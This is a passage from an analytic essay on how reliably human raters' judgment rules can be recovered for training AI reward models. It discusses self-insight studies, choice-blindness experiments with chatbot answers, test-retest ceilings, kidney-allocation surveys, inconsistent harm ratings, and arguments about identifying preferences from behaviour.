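Harries found that the doctors overstated some cues much more than others, but no doctor was significantly more prone to overstatement than the rest, which suggests that they shared an idea of what ought to matter. They also agreed with each other more in what they said than in what they did. In a second study, the doctors chose which facts about a patient to uncover on a screen. Their stated weights matched what they uncovered more closely than what changed their decisions. Harries concluded that the doctors based their accounts both on what they remembered looking at and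 on an ideal of good prescribing. A rater of chatbot answers who always checks for sources could similarly report that sources matter, even if they hardly ever change the rater's choice.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, objects that a mismatch between a rater's own account and the fitted model need not mean poor self-insight. The researcher recovers one model from the judgments, the rater recovers another by introspection, and either can be wrong, though researchers usually take the fitted model as the truth. Rakow ran the standard regression on the output of a statistical formula that used seven cues, and the regression detected only five. A person who followed that formula and truthfully reported using seven cues would have appeared to overstate the number.

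This objection weakens any result that depends on counting significant cues, such as the finding that seven doctors appeared to use family history, because a small but real effect can easily fail to reach significance. But the objection doesn't explain the whole gap in Harries's data. The doctors' average rating for family history was about 70% of their average rating for cholesterol level (6.2 against 8.7), while its average fitted weight was only about 16% of cholesterol's (0.06 against 0.38). A regression that fails to detect weak cues would not produce so large a difference, although doctors who used the rating scale unevenly might.

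Rakow also points out that the usual question forces raters to describe a weighted sum. He and his colleagues offered mental health staff descriptions of several kinds of rule, comparing them to everyday aids such as balance sheets and trouble-shooting guides. Many chose a rule that a weighted sum can't express. Anyone who decides that way will appear to lack insight when asked to divide up points. Harries had considered a version of this explanation, that the mismatch came from fitting linear models to doctors who used the cues nonlinearly, but rejected it after reanalysing some of her data.

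A researcher can avoid relying on a fitted model by teaching people a rule and then asking them to state it. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, did this with the prices of imaginary diamonds. In their first experiment, nine students saw 100 diamonds, each with scores from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carats. They guessed each price and then saw the correct one, which a computer had calculated as

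price = 500 + 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carats + random error

The students never saw the formula. Afterwards they ranked the four features and estimated how many times more important each was than the least important one. Across this experiment and a second one, with 17 people in all, prices calculated from the stated weights were close to those calculated from the true weights. John and Edwards called this strong evidence that people are aware of their cognitive processes, and offered it as a reply to Nisbett and Wilson.

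These results are good evidence that people can express weights as numbers when they know them, but weaker evidence that people know how they judge. In the first experiment, the fitted weights had a median correlation of 0.80 with the students' own price guesses in the last 50 trials, compared with 0.70 for the ratios the students stated. Three of the nine students gave weights that fitted their guesses badly. The students had also just received 100 corrections, which taught them how much each feature mattered. Raters of chatbot answers seldom learn whether they chose correctly, and experienced raters may judge so automatically that they have little to report.

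People might recognise their own policies even when they can't describe them in numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, studied students judging possible room-mates, after similar work in 1989 on job choices. According to Harries, the students picked out their own policies from among all the participants' policies far more often than they would have by chance. This counts against the view that people have only general theories about what matters, since a theory that everyone shared would not help a student identify their own policy.

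Harries doubts that recognising one's own policy shows more knowledge than ratings do, because success depends on how similar the policies are. If Ana is the only rater who cares about errors, she can recognise her policy without knowing any of its weights precisely, but she would need to know much more if she were choosing among ten raters who all care mostly about errors. Harries gave her own doctors a recognition test, with the policies drawn as bar charts, and rejected the idea that they had full insight but couldn't state it.

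### Reasons for a choice the rater did not make

Wu tested written explanations directly, using the kind of comparison that developers use to train reward models. The method comes from research on "choice blindness", in which experimenters secretly swap a person's choice and see whether the person notices. In the original study, participants chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

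Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Participants read both answers in each pair and picked the better one. On half of the trials, a new page then showed only one of the answers, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a written justification. In four trials per participant, the page showed the answer that person had rejected.

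Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of the 200 trials (9%). In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, but the next page showed an answer that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu had language models sort the justifications by which answer they drew on, then checked the results by hand:

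| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this is not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Draws on the answer the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Draws on the answer shown in its place | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The headline figure of 91% undetected swaps overstates how often participants invented reasons. In 69 trials, the participant praised something in the answer they had really chosen, apparently from memory, without objecting to the text on the screen. Participants clearly defended the wrong answer in 42 trials, which is 21% of the total, or 38% of the 111 justifications that drew on one particular answer without mentioning a swap. Some people may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. Eleven participants reported at least one swap when it happened, and nine others described the manipulation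 only in a questionnaire at the end.

Even so, the 42 cases show that a specific, confident explanation doesn't prove that the stated reason played any part in the choice. A company couldn't easily filter out such explanations either, because the justifications in undetected swaps were as long as the ordinary ones and took as long to write. Over a third of the justifications were also too vague to reveal a rule.

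The experiment doesn't show how often people invent reasons for choices that nobody has swapped. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so they may have had weak preferences between many of the answers, and weak preferences are probably easier to forget. The interface also made forgetting easier; Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen. Wu also notes that most raters of this kind don't write a justification for their choice. A contractor who can see all the answers while explaining a choice is less likely to defend the wrong one, but could still give a reason that didn't influence the choice.

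### Rules stated before choosing

Wu recommends asking raters for explicit criteria before they choose an answer, but did not test this. A rater who writes "accuracy first, then brevity" before seeing the answers can't have invented the rule to justify a particular choice. The researcher can also check whether the rule predicts the rater's next choices. The specialists who write rubrics for Mercor before they grade answers already work roughly this way.

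A rule stated in advance can still be wrong. The rater may base it on the same general theories that Nisbett and Wilson described, and then follow a different rule when judging. Stating the rule may also change how the rater judges. Harries cites a 1991 study by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler in which people who analysed the reasons for their judgments agreed less with experts than people who simply judged. If raters judge differently after writing down their criteria, the researcher recovers the new rule instead of the one the raters would otherwise have used.

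*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what happens to people's stated rules when they judge specific cases. In interviews, the researchers asked 20 members of the American public which facts about a patient should count in deciding who gets a donated kidney. They then presented three pairs of patients and asked each participant to choose between the patients in each pair and explain why. In the first pair, two facts that the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and had produced unstable answers in earlier research.

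Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant. One had said that a patient's expected working hours shouldn't matter, then wavered over a pair of patients because working hours seemed to indicate quality of life. Two others changed their view of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. If these four had written a list of criteria at the start, it would have been out of date within about an hour. Six participants said they were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients.

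Participants explained particular choices with the kinds of shortcut that the two-stage model of Cousins and colleagues is meant to capture. Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise reshaped a feature. Some dismissed small differences, such as two years on the waiting list. For hard choices, eight relied on a single important feature, and four gave each patient points. One participant compared the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if those years were close. None of these explanations would be easy to express as a division of 100 points.

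The researchers found that the reasons people gave for particular choices revealed more about how they decided than their answers about the rule as a whole. At the end of the interviews, the interviewers described five strategies: following one's gut, choosing the option one would regret least, choosing the most satisfying option, using if-then rules, and weighing the features. Many participants said weighing features matched their approach best, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. They also often confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

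The reasons people give while making a choice may fit several rules. One participant, comparing two patients, counted three advantages for one and two for the other, then added that dependents and years of life count for more. Tallying and a weighted sum both favour the first patient, so the explanation doesn't establish which rule the participant used. Keswani and colleagues also could not check the stated rules against later choices, because each participant judged only three pairs.

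*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a later comparison of this kind on a larger scale. The survey collected kidney choices over several sessions, mainly to study how people's preferences change over time. The 132 participants who completed all five sessions then scored the influence of each of eight features, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in their own words. The researchers compared these self-reports with importance values from logistic models fitted to the choices. These values measure how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions.

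On the scores, the gap between participants' descriptions and the models was largest among those who answered most consistently when they saw the same pair again. Their choices depended on few features, but they reported that many had influenced them. Less consistent participants used more features and also reported more, so their descriptions came closer to the models. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and it didn't appear in the rankings or the written accounts. The scores may therefore exaggerate it, since a participant who gives several features a moderate score will seem to spread their attention widely even if their ranking is right.

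These participants overstated the number of features they used, much as Harries's doctors had 30 years earlier. A reward built from such scores would favour features that had hardly affected anyone's choices. Rankings are less prone to this error because a rater can put an unused feature last without deciding how many points it deserves.

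## Whether raters have a stable rule to recover

Regression, written principles and self-reports are all used to find one rule behind a rater's choices. That rule is easy to find for a rater like Ana, who always picks the correct answer, but harder to find for a rater who prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday. The second rater may have made a mistake, been torn between the two answers, or begun to judge differently in between.

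### Disagreement, changed answers and changed rules

Two raters can each judge consistently and still disagree because their rules differ. The US agency that enforces safety rules for trucking companies noticed that fines for identical violations varied by region and investigator. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes how a team fitted an equation to each investigator's judgments. The equations showed that the investigators gave different weights to criteria such as culpability and past conduct. After seeing the weights, the investigators discussed them and settled on a shared formula.

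Raters with the same weights can disagree too, if they apply them unsteadily. Doherty and colleagues adapt the lens model formula to this case by putting a second judge in the place of the truth:

agreement ≈ G × Rₛ₁ × Rₛ₂

G now measures how closely the two judges' weights match, and each Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts one judge's judgments. The average Rₛ in Karelaia and Hogarth's review was 0.80. If two judges each had that Rₛ and used identical weights (G = 1), their judgments would correlate at only 0.64.

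*Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, counts both steady differences between judges and inconsistency within a single judge as noise. Doherty and colleagues object that steady differences often reflect honest differences of opinion. They estimate a judge's inconsistency as 1 − Rₛ², but that figure is too high for anyone whose rule isn't a weighted sum, as it was for Judge 18. Showing a judge the same case again measures inconsistency more directly.

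Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale for overall similarity, similarity of meaning and similarity of form. Each person rated three of the pairs again with the answers in the opposite order, which gave 24 repeats for each kind of similarity. For each kind, 16 to 19 of the 24 ratings were identical the second time, and none moved by more than one point. Ratings by two different people were more than one point apart in 16–22% of comparisons. These raters had steady standards that differed from person to person. However, the repeats came in the same session, sometimes after only 12 other pairs, so people may have remembered their ratings. Judging similarity may also be easier than deciding which answer is better.

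A rater can change their choices while following the same rule. A rater whose weights stay fixed will still waver over a close pair, and one who is indifferent between two options can pick a different one each time. A rule can also change without changing any choices. A rater who stops counting errors and starts picking the shorter answer will choose as before on every pair where the shorter answer also has fewer errors.

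### The reliability ceiling

If a rater wavers, even the rater's exact rule will sometimes predict the wrong answer. Suppose the rater chooses A over B with probability p each time the pair comes up. Two separate answers then match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a rater comparing two responses prefers the first with probability p each time, independently of earlier judgements. The best prediction is the more likely answer, which is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If p is 0.8 and the rater judges the pair twice, the two answers match 68% of the time, and no rule can predict more than 80% of the rater's answers on average.

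*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same rate of matching in a test with chatbot answers. People compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 pairs, or 68%.

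The ceiling is 80% only if every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that the raters were certain about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin over the rest. Their answers would still match 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), but the best rule would also be right only 68% of the time. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs falls between these extremes, so a test-retest rate gives a range for the ceiling:

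| First answer | Same answer preferred three days later | Ceiling on predictive fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) | 59–71% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) | 74–85% |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 (68%) | 68–80% |

These ranges are rough. With 46 repeats, the 74% has a margin of error of about 13 points. A rater who moved to "about the same" also counts as having changed, so some changes may not be reversals.

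The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, which the paper describes as approaching the raters' test-retest consistency of 73.9%. But 73.9% is only the bottom of the range for the best accuracy a rule could reach. A rule that captured everything stable in the raters' choices might predict 85% of them, so the similarity of the two figures is not evidence that the model had learned nearly everything it could.

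For numerical ratings, the correlation between a model's predictions and the ratings can be no higher than the square root of the test-retest reliability, which is why Hoffman divided by that square root.

### Kidney choices over two weeks

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports the two kidney studies that Cousins and colleagues later used to test their two-stage model. Every session repeated six of the 60 pairs of patients, with the patients and their features in a new order. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the four pairs that divided participants, 10–14% of answers differed from the participant's usual one (the abstract gives 10–18%).

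Haste does not seem to explain the inconsistent answers. On the divisive pairs in Study Two, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. Their choices varied most when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Mouse slips were probably rare, because people had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

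These results help explain why the two-stage model did not predict real people's answers better than logistic regression. Across the six repeated pairs, participants gave their usual answer 96% of the time in Study One and 93% in Study Two. If the other pairs were about as hard, no rule could have predicted much more than that, and both models already predicted around 90%.

Keswani and colleagues repeated the design on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*, the survey that also asked people to describe their own rules. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart on average. Each contained 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The measure of consistency for each repeated pair was

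response stability = times the person chose their usual patient / times the pair appeared

The paper describes stability as the share of answers that deviate from the usual choice, but its results follow the formula, which gives the share that match it. Someone who chooses patient A in 8 of 10 appearances has a stability of 0.8, or 20% changed answers. Two of that person's answers picked at random would differ about 32% of the time, so 20% changed answers on this measure is about as much inconsistency as 68% agreement in the chatbot test. The measure also slightly overstates stability, since a person who answered by coin toss all ten times would score 0.62 on average, not 0.5.

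People changed 6–20% of their answers on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. As in the earlier studies, people changed their answers more often when the two patients scored nearly the same under their own weights. They also did so more often if they used many features, and somewhat more often if they took longer to answer.

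To look for changes in the rule itself, the researchers fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs:

model stability = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means that the two models always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would produce. The researchers split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

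| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Reported pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features at the start, and growing reliance on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features at the start, then the same trend |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most features, with large shifts in their weights |

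Reward models made more mistakes on the people who were unstable on both measures. Bradley-Terry models with a neural network as the scoring function, fitted to each person separately, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these people than for those who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a single language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model did worse than the individual models in every group.

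The reliability ceiling accounts for part of the 16-point difference, so changes in raters' rules cannot account for all of it.

### Two models from one unchanged rule

Two models fitted to different sets of 60 answers will disagree somewhat even if the rater's rule never changes. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much. They wrote a fixed rule of the take-the-best kind and applied it without error to the pairs that each participant had seen, then fitted a model to each session of its answers. The table gives the average agreement between logistic models:

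| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the fixed rule | 90% | 89% |
| Two sessions of the same participant | 85% | 83% |
| Two different participants | 80% | 78% |

Models fitted to the fixed rule's answers disagree by 10–11% between sessions, purely because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Participants' models disagree more than that, and Boerstler and colleagues take the difference as evidence that people changed how they decide. But participants, unlike the fixed rule, answered inconsistently, and that noise alone might explain why their models disagree more.

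The researchers were also surprised that a person's model agreed with that person's other sessions only about five points more than with other people's models. The comparison is uneven, though. To compare different people, they fitted each model to all of a person's sessions, often ten times as many answers, so those models contain much less error.

We can roughly calculate the effect of noise by imagining a rater who has fixed weights on eight features, as in the larger survey, but departs from their usual answer on about 11% of random pairs, mostly those where the two options are nearly tied.

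1. If the features are on a common scale and the choices follow the logistic formula, 11% noise corresponds to a set of weights with a total length of about 5.
2. With 60 answers, the standard error formula for logistic regression gives an error of about 0.47 in each of the seven directions that could tilt the weights away from their true direction.
3. Together these errors come to √7 × 0.47 ≈ 1.24. Against a length of 5, that tilts a fitted model by about 14 degrees.
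4. Two models with independent errors of this size point about 20 degrees apart. They give different answers on about 20/180, or 11%, of random pairs.

The formula tends to understate errors in samples this small, so the true figure is probably higher. With chance agreement at 50%, a disagreement of 11% gives a model stability of 0.78, even though the rater's rule has not changed. If the rater departs from the usual answer 16% of the time, the calculated disagreement is about 14% and the model stability is about 0.71.

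Noisier answers lower both of the survey's measures, response stability and model stability, so noise alone could produce much of the 0.65 correlation that Keswani and colleagues found between them. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures may have changed their rules or applied the same rules erratically.

The survey's evidence that raters' weights shift has a similar weakness. The survey measures "model shift" by adding up the squared changes in each feature's importance from one session to the next. This sum can only grow, so it would rise steadily even for a rater whose rule stayed fixed, and faster if that rater's answers were noisy.

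Trends over time are better evidence, because constant noise would not produce them. Models from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, with a correlation of −0.12. For people who were unstable on both measures, models fitted to one session also predicted answers less well the later those answers were given, and this decline was clear for three of the four starting sessions. The most likely explanation is that people really did change how they decided to some extent, although their answers could also have become noisier as they tired.

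Participants with stable answers came to rely more on their most important feature. The researchers suggest that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them or may have been saving effort, and say that choices alone can't show which. An overseer would need to know which explanation is right before deciding whether to follow the earlier rule or the later one.

### Answers without a settled preference

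Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some raters give answers with no preference behind them, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. These raters differ from those who waver over a close pair, who may still care about what is in it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. They seemed to have no opinion, but answered anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

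Other answers reflect constructed preferences, which people form while answering and which depend on what the question emphasizes. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the facts are the same. They may also choose one option over another and then rate the rejected one higher.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale and sometimes scored the same answer more than once.

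| Kind of answer | Source | Example of one person's scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
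| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the answer or the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeats the user's words | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps not yet firm | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Use it for training |

The researchers classified 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They counted 25 non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference. Because they selected the cases for being inconsistent, these shares don't show how common each category is across all of PRISM's scores.

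The classification also depends on judgment. The researchers classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. But the rater who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might instead have had a constructed preference, thinking on one day that the greeting did its job perfectly and on another that it added nothing.

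### How common the inconsistencies are

For a broader estimate, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) differed by that much, and the median rater's own rate was 56%. Both figures probably overstate raters' inconsistency, because in just over half of the 136 cases the prompt or the reply was not identical, and a different reply may deserve a different score.

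The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. The average difference over all 683 pairs was 23.7 points. If only a fifth of the pairs differed by 15 points or more, that fifth would have to differ by at least 59 points on average, yet the 44 identical cases differed by 35.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) were at least 15 points apart. These ratings cover only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those, the researchers' analysis found one prompt more harmful than the other, so a rater should score them differently. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the rating pairs were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the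 same thing. On the four unequal pairs, 8% of the rating pairs put the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one.

The 29% figure is the most useful of these for recovering a rule, because it suggests that wording alone can change a substantial minority of harm ratings. It comes from only three pairs of prompts, so it may not hold for others.

Inconsistent raters could also change what a reward model learns. In PluriHarms, raters who were more inconsistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the others. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

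Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm judgments towards leniency, but their result may have a simpler explanation. A strict rater who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't be 15 points inconsistent, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep strict raters whether or not they judge more carefully. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some close majorities, and the 18.6% means little without that comparison. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

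Raters can be consistent and still answer a different question from the one intended. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet each could answer consistently when the question is repeated. Repetition would not reveal the misunderstanding, although recovering each rater's rule might.

### Whether better noise models are enough

Statistical models can allow for inconsistency in raters' choices. A developer can give each rater a separate reliability parameter, such as the β in Freedman's version of the Bradley-Terry model, and add effects for particular raters or items. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of situations, the model can treat that as a weak preference for A.

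Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist and that training on a weak preference is often reasonable. But they argue that the four kinds of response need different treatment, rather than one noise model with more parameters. A non-attitude contains no information about what the rater values, while a constructed preference contains some, provided the wording stays the same. They add that ordinary noise models assume errors are symmetric around a true value, whereas the errors in PluriHarms leaned towards leniency.

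The point about leniency is the weaker one. The cause of the lower scores is in doubt, and a model with a separate offset for each rater could correct for someone who always scores harm too low. A noise model can also handle many non-attitudes. If a rater chooses between greetings at random, a model that estimates reliability by topic will set β near zero for greetings, and those answers will barely affect the scores.

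Constructed preferences are harder to handle. Suppose a rater finds a request alarming whenever it contains technical vocabulary. If each request appears in only one wording, the rater's answers will look reliable, and the model will learn to score technical vocabulary as harmful. Adding a noise parameter can't correct this, because the data don't show that the same request in plainer words would have received a different score.

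A rater like this has a stable rule, but the rule depends on the wording. To recover it, a researcher would need the same items in different wordings and could treat vocabulary as a cue, much as the two-stage model treats a context feature. The researcher could then ask whether anyone wants a system to follow the rule.

Repeating and rewording every item may be too expensive for developers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest doing it for a small part of the data, but nobody yet knows how small that part can be. The 75 repeats in the chatbot test leave a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and more if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. The test is precise enough to show that raters are inconsistent, but not to distinguish a reward model that has reached its ceiling from one that is ten points below it.

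## Why the same choices fit different rules

Inconsistency makes a rater's rule harder to find, but several rules can fit even a perfectly consistent rater's choices. A rule is identifiable if enough data could distinguish it from the other candidates.

Two rules may agree on the cases a rater saw but disagree on others. Two different mental procedures may also give the same answer in every possible case. Because each choice reflects the rater's values, beliefs and mistakes together, one set of choices can have several explanations that call for different training.

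### Rules that agree on the sampled cases

Suppose one rater gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and clarity a weight of 0.2, and another rater does the reverse. If both cues are standardised and ρ is the correlation between them, the two raters' scores have a correlation of

(0.32 + 0.68ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

where 0.32 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.68 is 0.8² + 0.2². If accurate answers are usually clear as well, with ρ = 0.8, the scores correlate at 0.864 / 0.936, or about 0.92, despite the raters' opposite priorities. The table also shows how often they would choose the same answer from a pair, assuming normally distributed cues.

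| Correlation between the cues | Correlation between the scores | Pairs with the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 87% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 66% |
| −0.5 | −0.04 | 49% |

Noise makes the rules even harder to distinguish. Suppose the first rater breaks their own rule on a random fifth of the pairs. The right weights then predict 80% of the choices. The reversed weights predict 72% when the cues are correlated at 0.8, and 59% when they are uncorrelated.

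Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, points out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even when X and Y are uncorrelated. Dawes and Corrigan also replaced the weights in judges' equations with random ones, keeping only the direction of each cue. For Goldberg's clinicians, the fitted equations had an average accuracy of 0.31, compared with 0.30 for random weights and 0.34 for equal weights. In a study of graduate admissions, the accuracy was 0.25 for the fitted equations, 0.39 for random weights and 0.48 for equal weights.

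Weights some way from the best ones predict almost as well, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". This helps with prediction but makes a rater's rule hard to recover, because weights quite unlike the rater's own can fit the rater's choices nearly as well. He also says that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per feature before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The larger kidney survey had 60 answers per session for eight features, or 7.5 per feature.

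Making the cues uncorrelated makes the rules easier to tell apart, and choosing pairs on which the rules disagree helps more. If one answer is a standard deviation more accurate and the other a standard deviation clearer, the first rater prefers the accurate answer by 0.6 and the second prefers the clear one by 0.6. When the cues correlate at 0.8, these raters disagree on only about 13 in 100 random pairs, but a researcher can build a test entirely from pairs on which they disagree. A researcher can choose such pairs only for rules that someone has thought of.

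Two rules can be hard to tell apart because they rank the available options almost identically. In the 1970s, Hammond and Adelman helped Denver choose a new police bullet by having ballistics experts rate the candidates. Dawes reports that the ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. A councillor who always chose the less harmful bullet might have cared about the person shot or about bystanders, and watching the councillor make more choices among the same bullets would hardly have helped to show which.

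### Procedures that give the same answer

Two procedures can also agree on every case that anyone could construct. Hoffman gives an example with two cues:

J = X + Y

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

If X is 3 and Y is 4, the first equation gives 7 and the second gives √49, which is also 7. The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so a judge's ratings must fit both equations equally well. The two are equal only when X + Y is zero or more. With standardised cues the sum can be negative, and the second equation would then turn a low rating into a high one.

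Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a chemist who tests only composition can't tell them apart, but optical tests reveal different crystal structures. Similarly, an equation that predicts a judge perfectly describes the judgments accurately but leaves open how the judge makes them. Hoffman wrote that choosing between equivalent models would take "different criteria" from predictive success.

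The same problem arises with take-the-best, which makes the same choices as a steeply weighted sum when every cue is yes-or-no. If a rater compares answers on four such cues, no set of choices can show whether the rater stops at the first cue that differs or adds up steeply weighted points for all four.

Response times might distinguish rules that fit the same choices. A rater who checks the cues in order should answer quickly when the first cue differs and more slowly when only the fourth does, while a rater who adds up all four should take about as long either way. A researcher could also hide the cues and record the order in which the rater uncovers them, since a rater who decides without uncovering the fourth cue can't have added up all four.

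Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. People also slow down over close decisions, as they did in the kidney studies. Harries's doctors uncovered facts that hardly affected their prescriptions, so looking at a cue doesn't prove that it affected the decision.

Hoffman did not see this ambiguity as a problem, because a model can be scientifically useful without resembling the judge's thought process. He is largely right about training a reward model, since procedures that agree on every possible answer would reward the same outputs. But the difference between procedures matters when conditions change. If time runs short, a rater who checks cues in order of importance has already used the most important one, while a rater who adds them up may stop with a partial total.

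### One choice, several explanations

Even the Bradley-Terry model can't fully separate what raters want from how reliably they choose. If a rater picks A over B 69% of the time, the score gap may be 0.8 with a reliability β of 1, or 0.4 with a β of 2. In the second case, the rater cares less about the difference but chooses more reliably. Both cases rank the answers in the same order, so the ambiguity matters only when a developer wants to compare how strongly different people feel.

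Asking raters a different question can resolve this ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which each response has an average reward and a spread around it, and proves that comparisons alone can't determine both. Raters can supply the missing information by judging whether each response meets two fixed standards. Suppose the standards sit at 0 and 1 on the reward scale, and a response meets the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. If rewards are normally distributed, the response's average reward and spread must both be 1. This method requires the standards to mean the same thing for every response.

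Mistaken beliefs are harder to deal with than noise. Ben, who always chooses the more confident answer, might do so for any of these reasons:

| What Ben values | How he chooses | What would serve his values |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | He picks what he values | Reward confidence |
| Correctness | He mistakes confidence for a sign of correctness | Reward correctness |
| Hesitancy | He reliably picks the opposite of what he values | Reward hesitancy |

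All three explanations predict exactly the same choices. The last is far-fetched, but choices alone can't rule it out.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument. They address inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from someone's behaviour the reward function that the behaviour serves. Their argument runs as follows:

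1. Behaviour depends on two things that nobody can observe. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person values. The other is a "planner" p, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases. If π is the person's behaviour, then p(R) = π.
2. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. For every R there is a planner that produces π, if only because one planner produces π whatever the reward.
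3. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.
5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complicated than these absurd ones.
6. An observer therefore needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and can't get these from behaviour alone.

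Premises 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. Premise 4 measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd pairs. In the first, the person values nothing and the planner produces π. In the second, the person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, the person values doing anything other than what they do, and always takes the worst action. A program for any of these pairs needs little more than a description of π. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so no other fitting pair can have a much shorter program.

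They also show that reversing the sign of both the values and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The true explanation therefore has an alternative of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

Premise 5 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those people has to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and change their minds when someone argues with them. A reasonable account must settle these questions too, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this takes information that behaviour doesn't contain. They compare their conclusion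 to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra assumptions.
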